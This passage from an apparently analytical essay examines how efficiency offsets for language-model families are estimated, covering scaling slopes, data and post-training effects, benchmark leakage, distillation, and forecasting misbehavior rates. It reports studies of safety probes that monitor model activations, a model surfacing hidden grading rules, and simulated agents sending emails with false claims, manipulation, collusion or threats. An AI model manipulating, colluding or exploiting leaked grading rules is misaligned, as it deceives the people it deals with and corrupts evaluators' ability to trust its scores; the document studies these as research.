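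The difference in slopes has several possible causes. Errors in compute figures flatten a fitted slope, and only the larger half includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose compute figures are mostly guesses. The highest scores may also be approaching a ceiling below 100%, for instance because the exam's answer key contains errors. Or the returns to compute may really be smaller for large models. Whatever the cause, a slope that flattens at higher compute would help explain why Llama-2 70B scored above its prediction and GPT-4.5 scored below. At the larger half's slope, the increase in compute between the two models would add 1.7 to the logit instead of 2.9.

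Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time. It was 0.64 in the first period, with estimated increases of 0.13 (standard error 0.17) and 0.16 (standard error 0.19) in the later ones, neither distinguishable from zero. With standard errors this large, the test could easily have missed a change of a quarter or more.

### Efficiency gains that grow with compute

Experiments avoid most of these difficulties because the researchers choose the compute and the recipe themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with two architectures, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM is an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The Transformer replaced it, and nearly all current language models use it. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and were trained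 on the same web text.

For each architecture, the researchers fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls. It was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute factor M, meaning how many times more compute the LSTM needs to match the Transformer. If the LSTM uses C operations, then

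M = k × C^(1 − α_LSTM / α_Transformer)

where k depends on the two values of A. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and M would be the same at every scale, as a constant efficiency offset assumes. With the measured exponents the power is 0.28, so the factor nearly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. Within the experiments, it grew from 7.9 to 29.

The gains from most other improvements changed little with scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four later changes: to the activation function, the normalization, the way the model represents word order and the learning-rate schedule. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. By those figures, the modern design's advantage grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. The advantage was also small, at a factor of 1.33. Multiplying the gains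 measured for each change separately predicts a factor of about 3.5, so the gains overlap.

How developers divide compute between model size and training data also matters more at larger scales. Early practice, following Kaplan and colleagues, favored very large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers recommended a more even balance, known as "Chinchilla" scaling. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this balance improves compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations and about 18 at 10²⁴. A family that kept to the older rule would fall further behind with each larger model, so a single offset could not describe it.

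Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of large 2023 models and estimate that the improvements since 2012 raised efficiency by a total factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from the move to Transformers and the better balance of size and data. Earlier work by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implied a factor of 22,000 over the same period. At the scale of the smallest experiments, the total factor is less than 100, even with generous allowances for data, tokenizers and other changes.

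The 3,360 figure is very rough because it depends on extending straight lines about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, which used around 10¹⁷ operations. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding the result measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives anything from 485 to almost 36,000. The researchers also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers.

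The experiments partly support treating each public model family's offset as constant across scales. The change whose effect depends most on scale is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and almost every family in the observational studies is a Transformer. The effects of differences among Transformer designs seem much closer to a constant factor. But the experiments did not vary the training data, which many researchers think affects the exponent, and they did not include post-training. Current families may differ mainly in their training data and post-training.

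Scale can also affect different improvements in opposite directions. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, whereas Microsoft's advantage over Meta seems to shrink. Mertens and colleagues suggest that small models may be easier to experiment with and optimize. Across developers, they estimate that a tenfold increase in average model compute goes with a compute factor 6.6 lower, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

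When efficiency factors change with scale, the choice of baseline affects their trend as well as their level. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no progress when measured against ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are. A factor measured at one performance level may also not hold at others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, and adds that a fuller account would include dependence on scale.

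### Families with different slopes

The clearest recent evidence on whether families share a slope comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). A safety probe is a small classifier that monitors a language model's internal activations for signs of, for example, a false statement or a harmful request. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using up to a million labeled examples for each of six tasks.

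They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random pair of examples, one of each kind, in the wrong order. Guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels, the error falls as a power law in model size:

E = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The size of the model takes the place of compute here. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, the families differed as follows.

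| Family | Sizes | Largest ÷ smallest | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 |

At these rates, a tenfold increase in size would cut the error by 61% for Qwen3.5 and 21% for Ministral-3. The fitted errors at one billion parameters are much closer together, between 0.107 and 0.152, so the families differ more in slope than in starting point.

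A constant offset would describe such families poorly. The fitted lines imply that Ministral-3 would need 3 times as many parameters to match a Qwen3.5 model with 3 billion parameters, but about 50 times as many to match one with 8 billion. The estimate of 50 comes from extending Ministral-3's line far beyond its largest model, and a slightly steeper line would make it much smaller.

Some of the variation in slopes is noise. To see how much, Wu and Wei refitted the law to every run of neighboring sizes in Qwen2.5, the only family with seven sizes. The exponent for the whole family is 0.216. Pairs of neighboring sizes gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57, runs of three gave 0.10 to 0.28, and runs of four gave 0.17 to 0.25. The estimates stabilized once a run had about four sizes covering a tenfold range.

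By this standard, the shallow slopes of Ministral-3 (0.104) and OLMo-3 (0.174) could result from their narrow ranges. Qwen3.5 (0.405) and Gemma-4 (0.335) are steeper than any comparable run within Qwen2.5, so at least some families do appear to have different slopes. The slope also varies with the task, and within Qwen2.5 alone it ranges from 0.16 for spotting policy violations to 0.41 for spotting harmful requests.

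Wu and Wei also fitted a model with one slope for all families and an intercept for each combination of task and family. When they left out one language model at a time, the fitted model's predictions were typically off by about 24% of the probe's error. They did not run the same test with a separate slope for each family, so their results do not establish how much the shared slope reduces accuracy. Probe error also differs from alignment behavior, because it measures how easily a classifier can read a model's activations rather than what the model does.

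### When a family needs its own slope

Giving a family its own slope replaces one error with another. The shared slope is wrong for the family by however much its true slope differs from the average. The family's own fitted slope is unbiased under ideal conditions but noisy. Both errors grow in proportion to how far the forecast goes beyond the family's average compute, so the distance cancels when comparing them. If the shared slope is well estimated, the separate slope predicts better when

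τ > σ / √S

Here τ is the typical difference between a family's true slope and the shared one, and σ is the typical distance of individual models from their family's line. S measures how spread out the family's models are in compute. It is the sum of the squared differences between each model's log₁₀ compute and the family's average.

With σ at 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.41 for the three Llama-2 models and 0.16 for the seven Qwen2.5 sizes, assuming the Qwen2.5 models all saw the same amount of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that slopes within three Llama families had a standard deviation of about a quarter of their average. The same ratio applied to the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.789 suggests a τ of about 0.2, or less after allowing for noise. At 0.2, τ is slightly above the Qwen2.5 value and well below the Llama-2 value, so a separate slope would help Qwen2.5 slightly but would clearly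 be a mistake for Llama-2. This fits the earlier result for Yi-1.5, where a slope fitted to two models predicted much worse than a shared one.

The case for separate slopes is stronger for safety probes. The five families' exponents have a standard deviation of 0.12, half their average, although noise accounts for part of it. Exponents from three neighboring Qwen2.5 sizes typically vary by less than 0.12, and exponents from two sizes by more. Three sizes may therefore be enough to justify a separate slope, but four would be safer.

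A compromise is to treat slopes as random effects, as Cai and colleagues do with offsets. Each family's slope moves from the average slope toward its own estimate by a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²/S). With τ at 0.2 and σ at 0.3, Qwen2.5 would move 61% of the way and Llama-2 only 19%. A family with one model would keep the average slope. Estimating τ adds only one parameter but requires a reasonable number of families with several sizes each.

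A curve shared by all developers could explain the difference between the smaller and larger halves of the MMLU-Pro data, so it is worth checking for one before adding a separate slope for each family. A squared term in log compute would capture the curve with a single parameter. If analysts fit straight lines to curved data, families of small models will seem to have steeper slopes than families of large ones, even when their recipes are equally good. The fairest test is to hold out each family's largest model, fit the trend to the rest with and without separate slopes, and compare how well the two versions predict the held-out models.

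## Which differences in training recipe the offset absorbs

The size of an efficiency offset does not show what caused it. The compute factor of about 60 that Mertens and colleagues estimate for Microsoft could come from better training data, uncounted compute, or training that resembled the test. The cause matters for forecasting because better data may help on almost any test, whereas practice on multiple-choice questions mostly helps with that format.

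### Training data

Much of the web is repetitive or badly written, so developers filter it before training. A model that skips the worst text spends more of its compute on text it can learn from, so its family's offset should rise. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures this effect in a controlled experiment, using between 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations to train models on text selected to match ten benchmarks. The matched data gave a compute factor of 4.7 over unfiltered text and 1.8 to 2.8 over existing selection methods.

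At Mertens and colleagues' slope, a factor of 4.7 corresponds to an offset of 0.53, about the same as Meta's whole lead over small developers. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but data selection alone could plausibly produce an offset of ordinary size.

The gain was partly specific to the chosen benchmarks. When the researchers selected data to match a single benchmark, the model did very well on that benchmark, but it often did worse on the others.

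The mixture of training data can also help on one test and hurt on another. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) studied 92 open base models and found that those with more than about 20–25% code in their training data did better on the programming test HumanEval but worse on language tests such as HellaSwag and Lambada. A code share of 15–25% seemed a reasonable compromise.

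Models trained on more code also differ in other ways, so Liu and colleagues trained 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures to check the effect of code itself. The results mostly agreed with the pattern in public models. About 8% code was best for language tests alone, and 15–25% was best for language and programming together. Each run covered only 10 billion tokens, a tenth of its planned schedule, so this is weak evidence about large models.

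### Recorded choices in place of a family label

If researchers knew everything about each recipe, they wouldn't need a family label. Liu and colleagues tested how far public information can replace the label. For each model, they recorded architectural choices, such as the number of layers and the type of normalization, and the shares of web text, code, books and other sources in the training data.

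Many developers don't publish those shares. The researchers therefore had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorted the texts by type. Where the true share of web text was known, the estimated share correlated with it at 0.92.

They then used decision trees to predict benchmark scores, first from model size and training tokens alone, and again with the recorded choices added. Adding the choices reduced the error on every benchmark, with reductions ranging from 3% on MathQA to 28% on Lambada. The error fell from 8.1 percentage points to 6.9 on HumanEval, and from 6.0 to 5.1 on GSM8K.

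A family label seems to capture more than the recorded choices do. On Winogrande, the recorded choices cut the error by 9%. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, adding family intercepts to a compute-only line cut it by two thirds. On HellaSwag, the reductions were 19% and 28%, respectively. The two studies used different models and tests of accuracy, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, some important parts of a recipe, such as the details of optimization, rarely appear in public documents.

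The recorded training choices may also partly serve to identify the model family. All three Llama-2 models have the same data mixture, so a flexible predictor could use the mixture to recognize the family. Any resulting improvement in prediction would be weak evidence about the effect of the mixture itself.

Architecture mattered less than data. After a correction for publication bias, three popular design choices were associated with accuracy gains of 1.5 to 3.4 points. This is consistent with the small gains Gundlach and colleagues measured among Transformer designs.

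### The split between model size and training text

If a trend uses only total compute, the offset also absorbs differences in how developers divided that compute between parameters and training tokens. Llama-2 70B and Llama 3 8B took similar amounts of training compute, about 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ operations. But Llama-2 70B was trained on about 29 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B on about 1,900.

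Developers train small models for this long because small models are cheaper to run. Under the Chinchilla rule, training them this long wastes some compute, which should lower the offset. But *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that the two models perform about equally well. Either the penalty is small or something else in the newer recipe makes up for it.

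The effect probably depends on the skill. Cai and colleagues estimate separate slopes for parameters and tokens, with skills measured in standard deviations of the family offsets. By their coefficients, changing from the size and token count of Llama-2 70B to those of Llama 3 8B has these effects:

| Skill | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.69 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | −0.50 |
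| Common sense | −1.15 |

In a compute-only fit, the offsets would absorb these changes. Llama 3 8B would look inefficient at common sense and perhaps efficient at mathematics, even if both developers were equally good at everything else. The mathematics result is uncertain because the skill that includes mathematics in Sloth depends mainly on model size. Both studies keep the split between parameters and tokens out of the offset by entering the two separately.

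### Post-training at equal pretraining compute

Post-training usually adds little to a model's total compute, so the offset absorbs almost all of its effect. This effect is easy to see on public leaderboards because many people post-train the same base model. In Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard data, 633 models derive from Llama 3 8B and have the same pretraining compute.

Zhang and colleagues compared official base models with the 98th percentile of post-trained models at the same compute. The base models were close to that level on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the instruction-following test IFEval and the hardest tier of MATH. The gaps on BBH, GPQA and MuSR were much smaller than those on IFEval and MATH.

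This suggests that Mertens and colleagues' offsets, which come from MMLU-Pro, depend less on post-training than offsets from IFEval or MATH would. It also fits their finding that models differ much more in compute efficiency on MATH than on MMLU-Pro.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the upper edge of MATH scores for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Post-training doesn't account for all of this improvement, because newer models of a given size also tend to have more training data.

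Comparing a base family with its instruction-tuned version comes closest to isolating a single change in the training recipe. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following in every family they plotted, and that it had a larger effect than differences in size and data. The effect on knowledge was mixed. For reasoning, they report a moderate decline in a figure caption, but in the main text they find no clear rule, with some families gaining and others losing.

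Cai and colleagues made the same comparison for Yi-1.5 and Yi-1.5-chat. The chat models were clearly better at following instructions and otherwise almost the same, with perhaps a slight gain in mathematics. The two studies disagree about whether instruction tuning reduces reasoning ability, but in both, a single change in training recipe affects some skills much more than others.

Converting these gains into compute factors exaggerates the differences further, because instruction following improves slowly with compute. Suppose a model has one billion parameters and one trillion training tokens, and extra compute increases both by the same factor. Cai and colleagues' slopes imply that raising its mathematical skill by one standard deviation takes about 5 times the compute, while raising its instruction following as much takes about 16 times. A modest round of instruction tuning can therefore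 look like a very large gain in efficiency on a test such as IFEval.

### Practice on the kind of task in the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of how people will evaluate the model. A developer might add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. They don't consider this cheating, since the test questions stay out of the training data. But training on the test task should raise a model family's offset on tests of the same kind, and developers do it to different degrees.

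They took 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices. For each benchmark they fitted

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where c is the log compute at which models begin to beat chance, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

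"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. The data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which shrank the gap between them to about half a point on both benchmarks.

They also created the gap deliberately, using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the practice data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups were then fine-tuned on the practice data, the lead disappeared again.

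Differences between families shrank in the same way. Before the extra practice, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and every Pythia model was at chance level. Afterward, all three families followed similar trends. An analyst using the original scores would have given Qwen 1.5 a large efficiency offset, much of it due to practice.

These results may also explain why all the shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' data came between their first two periods, which divide at October 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that task practice also affects MMLU-Pro, so the apparent jump in efficiency could be partly due to increased practice.

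Another possible explanation for the GSM8K result is that the older models caught up by learning mathematics the newer models already knew, since training on 600,000 math problems probably teaches some mathematics. This is less of a worry for MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, because the practice questions came from other benchmarks and mostly involve reading comprehension.

The outcome also depends on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on four different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples, and its score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, varied by more than 16 points. They propose a method that doesn't need a training set. It uses reinforcement learning in two stages:

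1. The model practices on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. The model answers each test question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. It never sees the correct answers.

This could still overfit to the test questions, so Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

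They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After the two-stage practice, the lead almost disappeared. For a small Llama model, a lead of 49 points on MATH500 shrank to 6.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. I think this goes a little too far. Their method trains the base model with reinforcement learning on math problems, much like the training several of the fine-tuned versions had already received, so the base model may have acquired the same reasoning improvements. Still, if a few hundred training steps can close the gap, the original advantage is a poor guide to what the base model could do after similar training.

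### How the test asks its questions

An evaluation protocol covers how researchers give and score a test, including the prompt and the answer format. A protocol change that moves every family's score by the same amount on the logit scale doesn't change their relative offsets, but many changes affect some families much more than others.

ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, which takes as the model's answer the option it rates most probable as a continuation of the question. MMLU lists the options and asks the model to pick one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran each test in both formats. The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

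| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The questions cover the same material in both formats, so the newer models' advantage seems to come mostly from being better at multiple choice, not from knowing more. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because a model that had memorized the answers should also have done better in the cloze format.

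Test protocols can also differ when researchers combine scores from several sources. Wang and Heckel took the original scores for Qwen2.5-Math from published papers but ran the later tests themselves. Part of the 27-point gap may therefore have come from differences in prompts or scoring.

Base models are especially sensitive to format. The small Llama base model scored 0.6% on MATH500 in published results and 41% after the two-stage practice. That is a change of 4.7 on the logit scale, larger than any developer offset in Mertens and colleagues' table. A score near zero can mean that the model doesn't present its answers in the expected format, and an offset calculated from such a score would be meaningless.

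### Distillation and uncounted compute

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models still consistently outperformed their base models after both had equal practice on the task. DeepSeek distilled them from its much stronger R1 model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that distillation can improve reasoning in a way that familiarity with the task doesn't explain. This is only one group of distilled models, and the comparison doesn't separate the teacher's effect from the effects of other training choices.

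Distillation should raise the offset because the usual compute estimate includes only the student's training. For example, if a student with 8 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens written by a teacher with 400 billion parameters, the estimate would leave out the compute used to train the teacher and generate those tokens.

| Compute | Operations | Relative to training the student |
|---|---|---|
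| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² | 1 |
| Generating the text | 8 × 10²³ | 17 |
| Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 750 |

Generating each token takes one forward pass through the teacher, or two operations per parameter. Counting the generation alone would multiply the student's compute by about 18, enough to cancel most of the developer advantages that Mertens and colleagues estimate. It is less clear how to count the teacher's own training, since the developer would probably have trained the teacher anyway and can use it for many students.

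The two developers with the largest offsets on MMLU-Pro, Microsoft and Nvidia, have both released models of this kind. Ruan and colleagues suspected that uncounted compute for synthetic data makes Microsoft's Phi models look too efficient. Nvidia's Minitron 4B matched an older Google model using a fiftieth of the compute. Nvidia made it by pruning a larger model and then distilling it, and the compute figure appears to cover only the distillation run.

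Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A company that already has a strong teacher can train a good student with little additional compute, so the low figure is the right one for its budget. An estimate of the compute a developer would need to reach the same capability from scratch should include the teacher's.

### Leaked test questions

A model can score well on a benchmark by recalling the questions and answers if they were in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that some models have been trained on test questions. The paper prompted four recent base models with several solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after their answer. Some reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers.

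Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, 85% of those in the science test OpenBookQA, and 80% of those in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. The researchers recalculated the models' scores with every reproduced question marked wrong. The last column below converts the drop in average score into a compute factor, using Mertens and colleagues' slope.

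| Base model | Average score | With leaked questions marked wrong | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2% | 68.6% | 17 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0% | 75.0% | 2.3 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9% | 78.6% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 76.5% | 1.3 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjustment is too harsh because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked question if it hadn't seen it. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91% to 17% because the adjusted score counts only correct answers to the 20% of questions it did not reproduce. ERNIE got about 86% of those questions right, only 5 points below its original score.

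That comparison may understate the effect of leakage, because ERNIE could have been trained on questions that it didn't recite. Leakage probably added between 5 and 74 points to its GSM8K score, so the factor of 17 in the table is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

Leakage is harder to establish from scores alone. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, that scored 83% on BBH, while the next best version scored 36%. They suspect overfitting or leakage in such cases but did not investigate the cause. They also checked whether models released after the AIME 2025 mathematics contest did better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted. Among 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

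Post-training can also leak test content to a model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned what appeared to be hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks from a coding benchmark. Kimi K3, from the same developer, did so on one. In an offset for the developer, the resulting score gain would look like better engineering.

### Whether "efficiency" is a fair name

Maia Polo and colleagues use "efficiency" as economists do, to mean getting more out of the same inputs than other producers, whatever the reason. On that reading, combining data selection, architecture and post-training in one offset is not a problem, because these are the things a skilled developer does well.

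The stronger objection is that the economists' definition requires an accurate count of inputs and outputs. A farm that buys half-grown plants from its neighbor looks more productive than it is if the plants are left out of its inputs. Distillation creates the same problem when the compute used to train the teacher model isn't counted toward the student's. Leaked test questions distort the output instead, because they can raise a model's benchmark score above what its ability warrants.

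Task practice is harder to classify. It raises the score with little extra compute, so it is efficient if the goal is a higher score. But most people use MMLU to measure knowledge, and an advantage that disappears when the same questions appear in another format doesn't reflect greater knowledge.

The offset can fairly be called "efficiency" if that means how well a recipe turns the counted compute into a score on a particular test, but not if it means a developer's general ability to turn compute into capability. Controlled data experiments show that some recipes need several times less compute than others, but we can't tell from public scores alone how much of a given offset comes from such differences. A developer's offset should be called efficiency in the broader sense only if it persists when models have had equal practice for the test, the question format changes, the test questions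 are new and all the compute is counted.

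## Applying efficiency offsets to alignment behavior

An efficiency offset describes how much capability a family gets from its compute. To forecast how often its models misbehave, a researcher also needs to know how misbehavior changes with capability, and whether the recipe affects behavior in any other way. A simple model has a term for each:

logit(misbehavior rate) = a + λ × S + δ_f

S is the capability score and a sets the overall level. λ is the change in the logit per unit of capability, so it is positive if more capable models misbehave more. δ_f is the direct effect of family f's recipe, meaning how much more or less its models misbehave than equally capable models from other families. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse without making it less capable would lower δ_f and leave S unchanged.

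Compute enters through S. If one unit of log₁₀ compute adds θ to capability in every family, and α_f is the family's efficiency offset, then

logit(misbehavior rate) = a + λθ × log₁₀ C + (λ × α_f + δ_f)

The bracketed term is the offset that a fit on compute would estimate. Efficiency accounts for all of it only if every δ_f is zero, since a value common to all families would become part of the constant a. Ruan and colleagues assume this for capability tests, since their equation for predicting a target score from capability has no family term.

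### When capability might be enough

Some misbehavior comes partly from a lack of ability. A model may give false answers because it doesn't know the true ones, and this should happen less as capability rises, whoever trained the model. If δ_f is zero, the pooled trend can also predict the behavior of a family nobody has tested for it, using only the family's capability score.

The best evidence for pooling comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026). Nakao and Takemoto gave 270 harmful instructions to each of 72 language models in a simulated hospital robot setting. For 45 open-weight models from four families, they predicted the violation rate from model size and release date, with a random intercept for each family. Larger and newer models violated medical ethics less often, and the estimated variance between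 families was zero. A second fit, on the logits of 12,150 individual responses, gave the same result.

Nakao and Takemoto call their estimate of zero variation between families suggestive, because it rests on only four families. If the families truly differed by a standard deviation of five percentage points, a study of this size would still estimate zero roughly a quarter of the time. The Llama generations in the sample date from 2024 and the Gemma generations are newer, so the release date term may also absorb some of the differences between families. A date effect can just as easily reflect better safety training across the industry as better capability.

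*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides similar evidence from fine-tuned models. It predicts misalignment from training data, using a regression with four predictors. Dropping the term for the individual model lowered the score for ranking cases by at most 0.002, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dropping the base rate for the type of failure lowered it by 0.09. Fine-tuning may overwhelm the differences between the models it starts from, so this is weaker evidence about models as developers release them.

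A direct test of the family term would hold out each family's newest or largest models, as in the test for separate slopes, and predict their behavior with and without the term. A random split would put near-copies of the same model in both the training and test sets, making the term look more useful for forecasting than it is. If the term doesn't help, the direct effects may be small, or the families may have too few models to estimate them.

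### Rising within families, falling across them

Families A and B from the earlier invented example show what can go wrong without the family term. Suppose their capability scores S equal their earlier logits, so B has an efficiency offset of +1 relative to A. Suppose also that a = 0, λ = 0.5, and B's developer trains for restraint, so δ is 0 for A and −2 for B.

| Family | log₁₀ of compute | S | Logit of misbehavior | Misbehavior rate |
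|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| A | 23 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A | 24 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| B | 23 | 1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| B | 24 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| B | 25 | 3 | −0.5 | 38% |

Misbehavior rises with capability in both families, but a single line through all six points has a slope of −0.1. That slope is a weighted average of the +0.5 slope within families (40% weight) and the −0.5 slope between the family averages (60% weight). Because the more capable family misbehaves less on average, the single line makes capability appear to reduce misbehavior.

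The mistake matters most when predicting the next model's behavior. If B's developer trains a model with S = 4, the single line predicts a misbehavior rate of 31%, but the true rate is 50%. A fit with a family term would predict the true rate exactly.

The −2 is invented, but changes in recipe can have effects of this size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on nearly equal numbers of tokens. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. When asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, that model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary base model, a difference of −2.1 on the logit scale. On questions that had no matching synthetic documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

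Lost capability can't explain the effect. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the other, a difference of about −1.7 on the logit scale. Their average scores on seven capability benchmarks were 49% and 45%, a difference of only −0.16. For capability to account for the change in behavior, λ would have to be about 10, which is 20 times its value in the example. Because the experiment used one training run per recipe and simple two-choice questions, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the experiment is good evidence that δ_f can be far from zero.

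### Restraint expressed as compute

Fitting misbehavior against compute alone would give a slope of 0.5 and an offset of −1.5 for B. That offset combines +0.5 from B's greater capability with −2 from its restraint. A researcher can separate the two effects by using capability scores for the same models.

The usual formula turns the offset into a compute factor of 10^(−1.5/0.5), or one thousandth, so B is "1,000 times less efficient" at misbehaving. A 10²¹-operation model from family A would misbehave as rarely as B's 10²⁴-operation model. The arithmetic is correct, but the two models would have very different capability scores, 2 for B's and −2 for A's.

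The factor gets stranger as λ approaches zero, even though B's restraint stays at −2.

| λ | B's offset on compute | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 10⁻³ |
| 0.2 | −1.8 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | −1.9 | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0 | −2.0 | undefined |
| −0.1 | −2.1 | 10²¹ |

When the slope is zero, compute has no effect on misbehavior, so no amount of it could match B's lower rate of misbehavior. When the slope is just below zero, more compute slightly reduces misbehavior, so the factor is enormous. The behavior hardly changes, though. B's model with 10²⁴ operations misbehaves 14% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 10% when it is −0.1. If the confidence interval for the slope includes zero, the data can't rule out any of these factors.

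Some alignment behaviors seem to have slopes near zero. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation and emailed each other. Of 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. A model's profit when it ran a business alone did not predict how often it sent such emails. With 13 models, though, the study could easily have missed any correlation weaker than about 0.55.

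It is safer to leave the offset on the logit scale or report it as an odds ratio. A δ of −2 multiplies the odds of misbehavior by e⁻², or about one seventh, whatever the slope is.

Logits are also a problem for the safest models, since the logit of zero is minus infinity. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a study of models that use tools, fitted a logistic regression with an intercept for each model. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) had no harmful outcomes. Their intercepts had no finite estimate, so the regression included only the other 27 models, which had about 6,500 observations each. If the three safest models had as many, and the observations were independent, their true rates could be anything up to about 0.05%. A random effect would keep them in the fit by giving each a large but finite offset, though its value would depend heavily on the assumed distribution.

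The same regression shows that an offset is specific to the test used to estimate it. Switching from the prompt that stressed ethics to a neutral one multiplied the odds of a violation by 11.5, which adds 2.4 on the logit scale. That is more than enough to cancel B's lower tendency to commit violations, so offsets from studies with different prompts are not comparable.

### What a single offset conceals

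Opposing causes can cancel within an offset, so that if B's restraint were −0.5 instead of −2, its offset on compute would be zero and B would misbehave as often as A at equal compute. The two recipes would still carry different risks, because fine-tuning might remove B's restraint and leave its capability. With the original numbers, removing B's restraint would raise the misbehavior rate of its 10²⁴-operation model from 27% to 73%, compared with 62% for A's equally large model.

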